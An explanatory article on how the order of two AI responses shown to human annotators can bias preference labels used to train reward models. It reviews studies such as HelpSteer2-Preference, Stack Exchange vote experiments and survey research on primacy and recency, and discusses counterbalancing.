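# Order effects in human preference labelling for AI training, and counterbalancing

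## How are human preferences collected, and where does order enter?

In preference labelling, annotators (often called raters or labellers) read or hear two responses that an AI system produced for the same request and mark the one they prefer. Developers use thousands of these marks to train a reward model, a second model that can score any response. The scores then guide the training of the AI system itself. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

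When an annotator compares two responses, one has to go on the left and the other on the right, or one has to come first. An order effect is a change in the annotator's judgement caused by this arrangement alone. Much of the literature calls it position bias. Where it occurs, some labels reflect a response's position rather than its quality, and the reward model is trained on those labels too. The usual precaution is counterbalancing, in which the task designer assigns orders so that each response appears equally often in each position. Randomisation assigns positions by chance on each trial, so it achieves balance only on average.

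### One comparison, from prompt to stored record

In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) report an experiment on reading habits. Three people judged each pair of responses to 1,000 prompts from a public dataset that Anthropic had collected. For example, one prompt asks for interesting flavourings to mix into beef patties. One response suggests a teriyaki marinade or a Cajun mix. The other begins with condiments, then moves on to using mayonnaise as a weapon.

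Software assigns each response in a comparison to a position, or slot (left or right, first or second, A or B). De Langis and colleagues assigned the slots at random on every trial. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) describes the same precaution in an evaluation where three annotators compared 150 pairs without knowing which model had written which response.

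Then the annotator reads and chooses. One annotator picked the mayonnaise reply. People disagree a great deal on this task, which makes that choice less surprising. Agreement across the dataset was 0.25 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

The training file usually stores each comparison as a triple, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives as the prompt, the preferred response and the rejected response. For the beef patties, that would be the question, the mayonnaise reply and the marinade reply, whichever side of the screen the mayonnaise reply had been on, so the triple does not record the slot. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, instead use a prompt, a first response, a second response and a label of +1 or −1. That format can preserve the slot if whoever builds the file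 keeps the responses in the order in which the annotator saw them.

When several people judge the same pair, their answers have to be combined into one record. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) describes one of the few large open datasets of human preferences, which NVIDIA built with the data vendor Scale AI. Three to five annotators judged each pair on a scale from −3 to 3. The team kept the three answers closest to one another, averaged them and rounded the result. They discarded the 10% of tasks on which those three answers lay more than two steps apart and the 22% whose average rounded to zero, which left 7,118 pairs. Averaging cancels out individual quirks but not a bias that all the annotators share, so if everyone sees a pair in the same order, an advantage for one position remains in the result.

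### The Bradley-Terry model

To get from choices to scores, developers need a rule that connects the two. Most use the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952 and has long served to rank sports teams from match results. Each response i has a score s_i, and the chance that an annotator prefers it to response j is

P(i beats j) = σ(s_i − s_j), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Suppose the marinade reply has a score of 1.2 and the mayonnaise reply 0.4. The quality gap, d, is the difference between them, 0.8. Since σ(0.8) is about 0.69, roughly 69 annotators in 100 would choose the marinade and 31 the mayonnaise. On these scores, the annotator who chose the mayonnaise is in a sizeable minority and has made no mistake. The gap equals the log-odds of choosing the marinade, which is the natural logarithm of 0.69/0.31. The prediction depends only on the gap, so adding 5 to both scores would not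 change it.

Wang and colleagues build a reward model by adding a layer to a language model. The layer converts the model's internal representation of the end of a response into a single number, the score. Training minimises the average of −log σ(s_chosen − s_rejected) over the stored comparisons, which makes the annotators' choices as probable as possible under the formula.

The formula doesn't depend on the order of the responses. If the two trade places, the figure for the marinade response is still 69%. Sun and colleagues call this property antisymmetry, meaning that swapping the responses only reverses the sign of the difference.

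If annotators choose the marinade 75% of the time when it is on the left and 62% when it is on the right, no pair of scores can reproduce both figures. A model trained on equal numbers of each arrangement will predict a rate near 69%, which is about right. A model trained only on comparisons with the marinade on the left will predict 75%, and the marinade's score will include the advantage of being on the left as if it were quality. An extended Bradley-Terry model can include a separate term for display order, as *DIAL* (2026) notes, but the standard training objective has none.

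Order effects are harder to correct afterwards because each response is compared so few times. Sun and colleagues contrast reward modelling with Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare AI models. At the time of their figures, the site had gathered more than 1.7 million comparisons of 130 models, and each model had taken part in over 26,000 on average. If sides are assigned at random, a model appears on each side thousands of times. A response in a training set is typically compared only once, with one other response, so it appears on only one side and any balance has to come from the dataset as a whole.

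### Three meanings of "order"

So far, "order" has meant a response's position on the screen. It can also mean the sequence in which someone reads or hears the two responses, or where a comparison falls within a session. A study can control one of these without controlling the others.

In sequential presentation, annotators see one response after the other, so the response in the first slot is also the one they see first. In simultaneous presentation, both responses are available at once, usually side by side, so the slots are fixed but annotators choose the reading order. Recordings show that English readers do not always start on the left and work across.

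De Langis and colleagues blurred all the text and had annotators uncover it with the mouse, which recorded what each person read and when. In 54% of trials, the annotator went back to a part they had already left. About 18% of reading paths included a loop from one response to the other and back. Among annotators who re-read anything, 74% returned last to the response they went on to choose. The researchers suggest that people make up their minds and then check their choice, but people could also be favouring whichever response they read last, and the log alone can't show which explanation is right. Annotators also skipped words towards the ends of responses, on average about 22 in the response they rejected and 16 in the one they chose. Uncovering text with a mouse is slower and less natural than ordinary reading, so these rates may not carry over to other interfaces.

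Gaze tracking on normal text boxes gives similar results. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026) used webcams to track crowd workers' gaze through 695 side-by-side comparisons. Individual gaze paths moved back and forth a lot. On average, people read the left response faster than the right one and focused on the end of its first line and the start of the following lines, while in the right response they focused on the opening words. The finer details are uncertain because webcam tracking is coarse and 27 people did four fifths of the tasks. Still, a response's position seems to affect how people read it as well as when they read it.

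Primacy is an order effect that favours the response people read first, and recency is one that favours the response they read last. Writers often apply both terms to left and right positions in a side-by-side display, which assumes a reading order. A preference for the left response is primacy only if people read that response first.

A comparison's place in the session can also affect how it is judged. An annotator on the twentieth pair has had practice, may be tired, and remembers some of the earlier pairs. Carry-over is the influence of one comparison on the judgement of a later one. For instance, after several long, thorough responses, a short one may look thin in either slot. Swapping left and right does not correct for these effects, so De Langis and colleagues randomised the order of each person's ten trials as well as the slots. In *Same Words, Different Judgments*, an experiment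 on text and speech, Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026) logged which response came first and each trial's position from 1 to 20.

When annotators judge every turn of a conversation, the conversation normally continues from the response they chose, according to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. If the position of the responses changed an annotator's choice in the first turn, it would also change which responses they compare in the second.

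### Response formats

The form of the answer decides how an order effect can show up in the data.

In forced choice, the simplest format, the annotator must pick one response. Wang and colleagues left out an "equally good" option to stop annotators from avoiding a decision and to make them look harder for differences. They have some evidence that such differences exist, since annotators still showed a consistent preference for one response in 45.5% of cases where both had received the same helpfulness rating. But people who see no difference also have to answer, and if they do so by habit, such as choosing the left response when in doubt, that habit is indistinguishable from a preference in the data.

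A tie option, such as the button in Chatbot Arena, lets annotators report that they have no clear preference. The basic Bradley-Terry model allows only two outcomes, so analysts must decide whether to drop ties, count each as half a win for both responses, or extend the model.

In graded preference labelling, annotators rate how much better the chosen response is. Lambert shows a five-point scale with a tie in the middle, and an eight-point scale from Anthropic's early work, which has no tie option because it has an even number of points. Developers have often discarded the grade and trained only on which response was preferred. Wang and colleagues instead multiplied the training loss of each comparison by its preference strength, from 1 to 3. Their reward model scored 92.7 on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, compared with 91.5 without the multiplier.

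Grades also help to show which judgements are unreliable. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated 75 side-by-side judgements on a five-point scale after three days, without seeing their earlier answers. They favoured the same response 68% of the time. Consistency was so low among the "slightly better" judgements that the researchers tested their models only on the "much better" ones. Studies of order effects have to account for this inconsistency, because a person who reverses a choice after the responses are swapped might have reversed it anyway.

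In the remaining format, annotators rate each response separately, often alongside a comparison. Wang and colleagues had annotators rate each response on a five-point scale, from 0 to 4, for qualities such as helpfulness and correctness before stating a preference. *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences* (2026) describes a similar two-stage procedure. A five-point scale is crude because two responses can both deserve a 3 even when one is clearly better. Broukhim and colleagues instead had annotators rate each response on a continuous slider from 1 to 100, with the number hidden so that they would not anchor on it, and then choose A, B or tie.

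Order can also affect separate ratings, since the annotator usually sees one response before the other and may judge the later one in light of the earlier. Suppose an annotator would rate two responses 70 and 60, and coming second adds three points. The second response's slider rating includes those three points every time, but a forced choice between the two comes out the same in either order because they are ten points apart. Order changes a forced choice only when the two responses are nearly equal.

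## Do human annotators favour the response shown first?

### Where the claim comes from

Broukhim and colleagues found that participants who read or heard two responses in turn rated the later one slightly higher. This is the opposite of the common claim that the response shown first has an advantage. Broukhim and colleagues repeat that claim in their list of known biases in preference data, but the paper they cite for it, *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators* (Peiyi Wang and others, 2024), is about AI judges, which are language models that compare two responses in place of a human annotator.

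Older evidence from people mostly concerns lists. Voters tend to favour candidates near the top of a ballot, and users of search engines favour results near the top of the page. *Quantifying the Impact of Cognitive Biases in Question-Answering Systems* (Burghardt, Hogg and Lerman, 2018) cites this work and defines position bias as the tendency to choose items listed first. It adds that researchers have usually observed the bias when people choose among many items. Someone with twenty search results can stop at the third, but an annotator is supposed to read both responses, so a habit of stopping early has less opportunity to affect the choice.

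Even AI judges do not always favour the first response. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) presented 2,205 pairs of responses to twelve models in both orders, scoring each verdict +1 if the model chose the first response, −1 if it chose the second and 0 for a tie. The average was +0.14, a lean towards the first response, but the models varied widely. Qwen2.5-7B averaged +0.48, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 were within 0.01 of zero, and GPT-5 leaned towards the second response at −0.07. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith, 2026) found that all three of its judges leaned towards the second response. GPT-5.1 chose it 53.1% of the time, Gemini 3 Flash 52.1% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 61.2%.

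*Judging the Judges* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve AI judges on more than 100,000 comparisons and found that position bias varied with the judge, the task and the quality gap between the two responses. Results from one AI judge are therefore a poor guide to the bias of another, and an even worse guide to the bias of human annotators.

### Human labels on AI responses

The simplest way to look for an order effect in human labels is to count how often annotators prefer the response in each position. The count is informative only if the order was randomised before annotators judged the responses. Otherwise, the responses in one position may have been better.

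Wedgwood and colleagues report that people preferred Response B almost exactly half the time. The researchers assigned the labels A and B at random after people had made their choices, so this result doesn't show whether human annotators are indifferent to order. The preferences came from three existing collections: Community Alignment, a set of Chatbot Arena votes, and PRISM, in which people gave each response its own score on a slider. Combining and filtering these collections left 27,734 comparisons.

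Even if the annotators had picked the response on the left 70% of the time, B would still have won about 50% of the comparisons, because a coin toss for each pair decided which response became A. The same is true of any preference for either side, however strong. The percentages for the AI judges are meaningful because the models read the responses in the shuffled order. Measuring the annotators' preference would require the original positions, if the collections preserve them.

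Wang and colleagues (2024) reported how often annotators preferred each response in HelpSteer2-Preference. Across roughly 9,100 tasks, they preferred Response 2 in 41.6% and Response 1 in 36.5%. In the remaining tasks, the averaged verdict rounded to zero. Excluding those, Response 2 won 53% of the time. Chance alone would rarely produce a difference of more than two points across this many tasks, so the 5.1-point difference needs another explanation.

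Wang and colleagues offer two possible explanations for the second response's advantage. Stronger models may have supplied more of the second responses if the sampling was uneven. Or annotators may have been more impressed by the response they saw later, which would be a recency effect. Either way, the team had no reason to suspect that annotators favoured the first response.

In the separate helpfulness ratings, Response 2 scored higher in 39.3% of tasks and Response 1 in 33.9%, almost the same difference as in the preferences. Either better responses in the second slot or an order effect could produce this difference, since order can affect separate ratings as well as choices.

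The strength of the preferences is more suggestive. The averaged verdict was "slightly better" for Response 2 in 18.5% of tasks and for Response 1 in 14.8%, which accounts for 3.7 points of Response 2's 5.1-point lead. Response 2 won 56% of the slight preferences but only 52% of the clearer ones. If stronger models had supplied the second responses, the lead would probably be at least as large among the clear preferences, since a better model wins some comparisons easily. An order effect that only tips close decisions would appear mainly among the slight preferences, as the lead does here. This is only a hint, because models of nearly equal strength could also produce many narrow wins.

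Wang and colleagues call the difference small and contrast it with position biases of 25% to 75% in AI judges. Those figures are not directly comparable. For AI judges, researchers usually present the same pair in both orders and count how often the judge picks the same position both times. The 5.1 points are a net difference across thousands of different pairs, so leanings toward the first response and toward the second cancel each other out.

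An average position-bias score near zero can hide order effects in individual comparisons. In PRIMEAPE, the AI judge Qwen3-32B averaged −0.01 but kept its verdict in only 68% of comparisons when the responses swapped places, although some of those changes may have been random. A group of people could also look neutral on average if some favoured the response on the left and others the one on the right.

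PRIMEAPE's human labels lean in the opposite direction from HelpSteer2-Preference's. Fifteen experienced annotators compared response pairs in seven languages on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality. Excluding ties, they chose Response A in 58% to 64% of judgements on every criterion except safety, where the direction varied by language. They spent an average of 12 minutes on each example and had to justify every verdict in writing. Overall quality had about 1,900 untied judgements, so a lead this large is very unlikely to be chance.

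Response A's lead could easily have a cause other than order. For each instruction, the team took one response from each of five models and formed all ten possible pairs. In describing the pairing, they give no rule for which response became A. If a script had worked down a list of models, the first model would have been Response A in all four of its pairs, and the last would have been Response B in all four. A strong model near the top of the list would then give A a lead even if annotators ignored position.

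The lead on truthfulness is another reason for caution. The guidelines told annotators to check facts against reliable sources, and a fact is equally correct in either position, so order should matter less there. Only one annotator labelled each pair, so nobody labelled it in the reverse order. The AI judges saw every pair in both orders, and their verdicts, averaged over the two, would show whether the responses labelled A were better, at least by the judges' standards.

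Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, found what looks like a preference for the first item in a related task. They gave people difficult questions along with an AI model's two most likely answers, each with a brief explanation. In a qualitative analysis, they found that participants anchored on the first answer and discounted the second, even when the second was correct. This may have been sensible if the model's likelier answer came first, since that answer had the better chance of being correct, and participants might have favoured it even if it had been shown second.

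### Votes on Stack Exchange

A change to the sorting rule on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, provides a better test of order. Users vote on answers, and the site lists them by score. Until August 2009, it listed tied answers from oldest to newest. From then on, it ordered them at random. This natural experiment let researchers compare how an older answer fared when it always appeared above a tied newer one with how it fared when it appeared above only half the time.

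Two teams did this and reached different conclusions. Burghardt and colleagues report that Oktay, Taylor and Jensen (2010) found no statistically significant order effect, and believe the earlier team pooled all the votes. They split the votes by the number of answers on the page and concentrated on Stack Overflow, the network's programming site, which had about 200,000 votes from before the change and 2.8 million from after it. They left out votes where more than two answers were tied and votes on questions that already had an accepted answer. The older of two tied answers was up to 30% more likely to receive the vote when the site always listed it first than when the order was random.

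The 30% is a relative figure and applies to pages with many answers. With 15 answers visible, the older answer's chance of getting the vote was about 45% when it came first and about 35% when the order was random. Since a random order puts it first half the time, Burghardt and colleagues infer that its chance was about 25% when it came second, which would mean that moving up one place nearly doubled its chance. The effect was smaller on pages with few answers, which most resemble a preference comparison.

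That pattern may explain why the two analyses disagree. Most questions have few answers, so pooling all the votes would dilute an effect that is strongest on pages with many answers. The 2010 study also had far fewer votes from after the change. Comparing two periods can mislead, because the site's users may have changed over the years. Burghardt and colleagues checked for this by using only data from within six months of the change, and their conclusions held.

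Unlike annotators, Stack Overflow voters choose which questions to open and whether to vote, don't have to read every answer, and can see each answer's score.

### An experiment with two answers or eight

Burghardt and colleagues also ran an experiment that comes closer to preference labelling. They recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, and asked them to pick the most correct answer to each of ten questions from a Stack Exchange forum for English learners. The page listed two or eight answers, one below another, in an order randomised for each worker. Almost all the workers went from top to bottom, so they normally saw the top answer first.

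Burghardt and colleagues found that workers favoured answers near the top when shown eight, but favoured the bottom answer when shown two. They had not expected this reversal and left explaining it to future work. The two-answer result came from 913 judgements and had a p-value below one in a million. On a simple test of proportions, a p-value that small requires the bottom answer to win at least 58% of the time.

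Changing how the page displayed the same questions and answers reversed the direction again, turning an advantage for the second answer into an advantage for the first. Another group of workers saw a score next to each answer and read that it was the number of people who had chosen that answer before. The page sorted the answers by score, but the researchers had generated the scores at random, so the order was still arbitrary. The top answer received 58% of choices when there were two answers, and the top four received 68% when there were eight.

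Burghardt and colleagues found a similar pattern in 790,000 real votes from Stack Exchange's non-technical sites, cast when two answers were visible. The split between the top and bottom answers was almost exactly the same as in the experiment with invented scores. On the real sites, the top answer was there because of earlier votes and was presumably better on average, so one would have expected it to get a larger share of the votes than an answer that was on top by chance.

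For choices between two written texts, the experiment is stronger evidence than either slot count, because the workers saw the answers in a random order. But it differs from preference labelling in that forum users wrote the answers, the questions were all about English, and workers judged which answer was most correct rather than which they preferred.

### Earlier comparisons in the same session

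Carry-over is harder to measure than a preference for one slot, because a study has to relate each judgement to the comparison before it. Broukhim and colleagues looked for changes over a session of 20 trials. Average ratings barely changed, with an estimated trend of 0.03 points on the 100-point scale and a 95% confidence interval from about −1 to 1, but participants got faster, especially those who were reading.

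Stable averages make it unlikely that ratings drift much during a session, as they might if a tired annotator marked everything down. They do not rule out carry-over, such as a poor pair making the next pair look better or an excellent pair making the next look worse. If good and poor pairs come in random order, these two shifts roughly cancel over a session and the average stays flat. Detecting them would require checking whether ratings fall after strong pairs and rise after weak ones.

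The way researchers build a set of pairs can also make carry-over more likely. In PRIMEAPE, each response appears in four of the ten pairs for its instruction. An annotator who received several of those pairs might repeat an earlier opinion of the response instead of making a fresh comparison. Tests on AI judges cannot show whether this happens, because Mikhailov and colleagues gave them each pair in a separate call, with no memory of the others.

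Burghardt and colleagues limited each worker to ten questions because earlier research on question-and-answer sites had found that performance declines over long sessions. This limits fatigue, but earlier questions could still affect answers to later ones, even in a short session.

### The human results compared

| Study | What people saw | Slot with the advantage | Size | Random slots when people judged? |
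|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, HelpSteer2-Preference | Two AI responses | Second | 41.6% against 36.5% of tasks | Uncertain |
| Mikhailov and colleagues | Two AI responses | First | 58–64% of untied judgements, except on safety | Uncertain |
| Wedgwood and colleagues | Pairs from three existing collections | Unknown | 50%, a product of the shuffle | Uncertain; the shuffle came afterwards |
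| Xu and colleagues | Two AI suggestions with explanations | First | Qualitative finding | Uncertain |
| Oktay, Taylor and Jensen | Tied answers in a list with scores | Neither | No significant effect | Only after August 2009 |
| Burghardt and colleagues, Stack Overflow votes | Tied answers in a list with scores | First | Up to 30% more likely to get the vote; less with few answers | Only after August 2009 |
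| Burghardt and colleagues, experiment without scores | Two answers in a list | Second | At least 58%, inferred from the p-value | Yes |
| Burghardt and colleagues, experiment without scores | Eight answers in a list | Top of the list | Fewer choices for lower answers | Yes |
| Burghardt and colleagues, experiment with invented scores | Two or eight answers in a list | Top of the list | 58% for the top one of two; 68% for the top four of eight | Yes |
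| Broukhim and colleagues | Two responses in turn, as text or speech | Second | About 2.6 points out of 100 | Yes, with counterbalancing |

These results do not support a general preference for the first response. In the experiments where people judged exactly two items in a random or balanced order, the first did better only when invented scores accompanied the answers. The second did better when there were no scores or when people considered the responses one at a time.

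That is too little evidence to conclude that annotators generally favour the second response instead. HelpSteer2-Preference and PRIMEAPE are the closest to everyday preference labelling, but they disagree, and in both, one slot may have held better responses. Correcting every label for a presumed first-slot advantage could make the labels worse, so developers have to measure the direction of the bias on the interface their annotators use.

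## Why would the order of two responses change a judgement?

An annotator might favour the first response because it received more attention, or the second because it is fresher in memory. Psychologists and survey researchers have found evidence for both tendencies. Which is stronger depends on how many options people have, whether they read or hear them, and how good the options are. The human studies differ on these points, which may help explain why some found an advantage for the first response and others for the second.

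### Settling for the first acceptable answer

Satisficing, a term from the economist Herbert Simon, means settling for an option that is good enough instead of searching for the best. Krosnick and Alwin (1987), in *An Evaluation of a Cognitive Theory of Response-Order Effects in Survey Measurement*, apply the idea to questionnaires, where two habits produce primacy, a bias towards the options presented first. Respondents lose nothing by giving a merely acceptable answer, so many take the first one they come to. They also think harder about the early options, and by the time they reach the later ones, they are preoccupied with thoughts about the earlier ones, mostly reasons for choosing them.

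When an interviewer reads the options aloud, the theory predicts the reverse, a recency effect. The second option interrupts respondents' thinking about the first, and interviewers usually pause longest after the last one, so respondents think of reasons for choosing the option they have just heard.

Krosnick and Alwin tested only the prediction about reading. In the 1984 General Social Survey, a national US survey, interviewers handed people a card listing 13 qualities of a child and asked for the three most desirable. About a third of the respondents got the list in reverse. When honesty was third on the card, 65.7% of people chose it, compared with 48.4% when it was eleventh. For good manners, the share fell from 26.4% at the top to 10.1% at the bottom. The effect was stronger among people with less schooling and smaller vocabularies, as one would expect if choosing carefully takes them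 more effort.

Order made almost no difference when the same people then picked the three least important qualities. Krosnick and Alwin suggest this was because the remaining list was shorter and already familiar. Re-reading two responses also makes annotators familiar with both, so it should weaken this kind of primacy.

The theory also predicts that people stop early mainly when they have many options and several seem about equally suitable. That may be why Burghardt and colleagues found primacy with eight answers but not with two. An annotator comparing two responses can still satisfice by finding the first acceptable and then skimming the second.

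Speed may also matter. Carney and Banaji (2012), in *First Is Best*, found that people were more likely to choose the first of two consumer items when the items appeared in quick succession. The interruption account doesn't easily explain this, since the second item must have cut short any thinking about the first. They suggest that the preference comes from automatic judgement. If so, it is more likely to affect an annotator rushing through one-line replies than one who spends several minutes on a pair.

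### Two options over the telephone

*Response Order Effects in Dichotomous Categorical Questions Presented Orally* (Holbrook, Krosnick and colleagues, 2007) tested the prediction about listening. The paper analysed 548 experiments from telephone surveys that the polling company Gallup ran between 1995 and 2000. Each experiment offered two options, and about half of the respondents, chosen at random, heard them in reverse order.

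On average, an option's share of the answers was 2.19 percentage points higher when it came last than when it came first, which is equivalent to the last option winning about 51.1% of the time. Recency was statistically significant in 19.2% of the experiments and primacy in 1.8%, so the direction fits the theory. The other 79% had no significant effect.

Recency was stronger when questions were hard to understand, and about two points stronger when the options were full sentences instead of single words. It also grew as people answered more questions, though not within the first twenty. Respondents who had attended college shifted by 0.57 points, compared with 2.89 for those who had not finished high school. Spoken AI responses are much longer and harder to take in than survey options, which suggests a stronger effect in AI training data. But many annotators are well educated, and developers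 pay them to concentrate, which suggests a weaker one.

The wording of the question mattered too. People who hear "Which of the following" know to wait for the options, whereas people who hear "How do you feel about President Bill Clinton? Is he trustworthy or dangerous?" can form an opinion before they hear any. Questions of the second type had about 1.5 points less recency. Holbrook and colleagues suggest that some respondents already had an answer in mind and took the first option that matched it. In recordings of 71 interviews, the pause after an opening question of this type averaged 0.38 seconds, compared with 0.32 seconds between the options of a question without one, but this difference could be due to chance.

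A prompt may work like one of these opening questions. An annotator who knows the answer can check the first response immediately, while one who doesn't may have to wait for the second and compare them. If so, the recency effect should be stronger on unfamiliar topics.

### Memory and the time-order error

Someone who has just finished the second of two 400-word responses may have forgotten the details of the first. Survey researchers give memory a limited role in order effects, and Krosnick and Alwin regard it as irrelevant when the options are on a card or the list is short and easy to remember. Two AI responses are a short list, but long responses are hard to remember. If people favour the second response because they remember it better, its advantage should grow with length and delay, and shrink when the annotator can look back. It should also be larger for speech than for text, although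 Broukhim and colleagues found no such difference.

Remembering the second response more freshly doesn't by itself explain why people would prefer it, because if the response is poor, its faults are fresh too. Older research addresses this problem.

In 1860 Gustav Fechner, the founder of psychophysics (the measurement of how sensations relate to physical stimuli), noticed that people who compare two equal stimuli in succession often judge one to be greater. For example, the second of two identical weights may feel heavier. He called this the time-order error. Hellström, in *Time-Order Effects for Aesthetic Preference*, applies to preferences a model that he first developed for loudness. In this sensation-weighting model, people do not compare their raw impressions. They blend each impression with a reference level, roughly their sense of a typical item, and compare the blends:

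d = k{[s₁ψ₁ + (1 − s₁)ψr₁] − [s₂ψ₂ + (1 − s₂)ψr₂]}

Here ψ₁ and ψ₂ are the impressions of the first and second items, ψr₁ and ψr₂ are the reference levels, s₁ and s₂ are weights, and k sets the scale. The value d is the difference the person perceives, so it can change with order, unlike the quality gap. A positive d favours the first item and a negative d favours the second. Blending helps when an impression is noisy or partly forgotten, because the typical value fills in for what is missing.

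Suppose an annotator compares two responses that both deserve 70 out of 100. Let both reference levels be 50 and k be 1. The first response has faded a little in memory, so its weight is 0.6, while the second has a weight of 0.8. The blend is 0.6 × 70 + 0.4 × 50 = 62 for the first response and 0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 50 = 66 for the second. The perceived difference is −4, so the annotator leans towards the second response.

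If both responses deserve only 30, the lean reverses. The blends are now 38 and 34, because the reference level pulls the first response up further than the second. When the two items are equal and share one reference level, the formula reduces to

d = k(s₁ − s₂)(ψ − ψr).

If people give more weight to the second item, they should prefer the second of two good items and the first of two bad ones. Hellström cites an experiment by Koh (1967) in which people who heard musical excerpts six seconds apart preferred the second of two equally pleasant excerpts and the first of two equally unpleasant ones.

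Hellström's own experiments support the unequal weights more clearly than the overall bias. In one, 32 students compared colour patterns shown for a tenth of a second each, and in the other, 30 people compared jingles lasting 1.4 seconds. The second item had significantly more weight in both experiments. It also won slightly more often, but that could be due to chance. Fading memory of the first item may not be the whole explanation, because longer pauses between the jingles widened the gap mainly by raising the weight of the second jingle, with no clear drop in the weight of the first.

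Colour patterns and jingles are very different from two paragraphs of advice, so the model may not apply to AI responses. If it does, the direction of the order effect depends on how good the responses are compared with what annotators expect. A dataset from a strong AI system could have a second-slot advantage, and one from a weak system could have a first-slot advantage. In a dataset with both kinds of pair, the two effects could cancel out. Earlier pairs in a session might also change the annotator's reference level, which would be one cause of carry-over between pairs.

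### The first response as a standard

An annotator who reads one response first can also judge the second against it. Krosnick and Alwin expect this to favour the first option, because people give special significance to whatever sets the standard. Research on consumer choice suggests that the comparison favours the second.

Basu and Savani (2019), in *Choosing among options presented sequentially versus simultaneously*, review experiments on both kinds of presentation. People tend to compare options feature by feature when they see them together. When they see them one at a time, they form an overall impression of each and compare it with what they remember of the earlier ones, or with an ideal. This makes the new option's unique features stand out. In an experiment by Bruine de Bruin and Keren (2003), participants saw three college rooms, each with its own attractions but all with the same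 drawbacks. They concentrated on the attractions of the room they had seen most recently and paid little attention to the drawbacks.

The habit of focusing on the later option's unique features favours that option only when those features are good. Suppose two AI responses give the same correct explanation, and the second adds a helpful example. The example stands out, so the second response gains. If the second response adds a factual error instead, the error should stand out, and the response should lose by more than if it had come first.

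Presenting the options together reduced the order effect for the rooms and removed it in an experiment with chocolate cakes. It also seems to improve choices. In *Choosing one at a time?* (Basu and Savani, 2017), people found the best option in a set more often when the options appeared together. In some of this research, sequential presentation made a difference even when people could go back to earlier options.

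People shown options side by side may still consider them one at a time. Basu and Savani give the example of a recruiter who has all the CVs laid out on a table but reads them one by one. An annotator with two long responses on the screen may do the same, which would make the judgement mostly sequential even though both responses are visible.

The wording of the comparison can also determine which item becomes the standard. Hellström describes a survey by Wänke, Schwarz and Noelle-Neumann (1995) in which 35% of students found tennis more exciting than soccer when the question named tennis first, and 77% did when it named soccer first. When the same students compared their male and female teachers, the group named first had the advantage. Wänke proposes that people asked to compare X with Y start from X's features and check whether Y has them, so reversing the question changes which features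 they consider. Hellström argues that sensation weighting would give the same results if students thought well of the sports and poorly of the teachers, but the survey did not show that they did.

For words side by side on a page, Englund and Hellström found the opposite of the pattern in music. People tended to prefer the left, first-read item of two attractive ones and the right item of two unattractive ones. In the model, the first item therefore had more weight. Participants answered by choosing statements such as "apple I like more than pear", and Englund and Hellström (2013), in *Beware how you compare*, trace the effect to the direction of the comparison. The label on a preference scale could therefore affect judgements, because "Response A is better than Response B" makes A the subject and B the standard, whichever the annotator read first.

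The effect of order does not always depend on the quality of the options. In another experiment by Carney and Banaji, being first increased preference even for a criminal.

### Why close pairs should be most affected

If only one of two responses is acceptable, a satisficing annotator chooses it in either position, so order affects their choice only when both are acceptable. Under sensation weighting, order is also most likely to change the judgement when the responses are close in quality. The table applies the weights and reference level from the earlier example to pairs of unequal quality.

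| First response | Second response | Blend for first | Blend for second | Perceived difference | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 74 | 70 | 64.4 | 66 | −1.6 | Second |
| 70 | 74 | 62 | 69.2 | −7.2 | Second |
| 90 | 70 | 74 | 66 | +8 | First |
| 70 | 90 | 62 | 82 | −20 | Second |

The response with a quality of 74 loses to the one with a quality of 70 when it is shown first, but wins when it is shown second. The response with a quality of 90 wins in both positions. A response shown first needs a quality of about 77 to beat one with a quality of 70.

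Real choices also vary by chance, but the same logic applies. In the Bradley-Terry model, suppose being second adds 0.4 to a response's log-odds of winning and being first subtracts 0.4. If two responses are equally good, each wins 60% of the time when second and 40% when first. If one response is ahead by 3 in log-odds, it wins 97% of the time when second and 93% when first. The same shift in log-odds thus changes the win rate by 20 percentage points for the equal pair and about 4 for the unequal pair, which fits the pattern of "slightly better" verdicts in HelpSteer2-Preference.

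A pair can also be close because the responses have different strengths that are hard to compare, such as when one is thorough and the other brief. The annotator then has to decide which quality matters more, and may not have decided before seeing the pair.

### Preferences made on the spot

The mechanisms so far assume that annotators have a preference, which order then distorts. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, question whether they always do. Some answers are what survey researchers call non-attitudes, given out of politeness or duty without an opinion behind them. Others are constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind. One annotator gave the same neutral reply to a question about whether Kanye West is a good role model a score of 87 on one occasion and 54 on another. The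 reply could look balanced or evasive. In a paired comparison, reading a blunt reply first might bring one of those interpretations to mind.

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistent ratings in PRISM's response scores and in PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rated how harmful prompts were. They used software to find pairs of very similar items rated by the same annotator, and counted a pair as inconsistent if its ratings differed by at least 15 points on the 100-point scale both datasets use. They found that 19.9% of the pairs in PRISM and 35.7% in PluriHarms were inconsistent.

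The PluriHarms figure overstates the problem, because four of its seven prompt pairs differed in ways that should have affected the rating. Among the three pairs with equivalent meanings, 29% of the ratings differed by more than 15 points and 17% by more than 30. One annotator gave the maximum harm score to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and zero to a rephrased version.

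In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the annotators also rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average than the less consistent half. Removing the highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. The new verdicts are not necessarily better, since consistent annotators may simply be stricter. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

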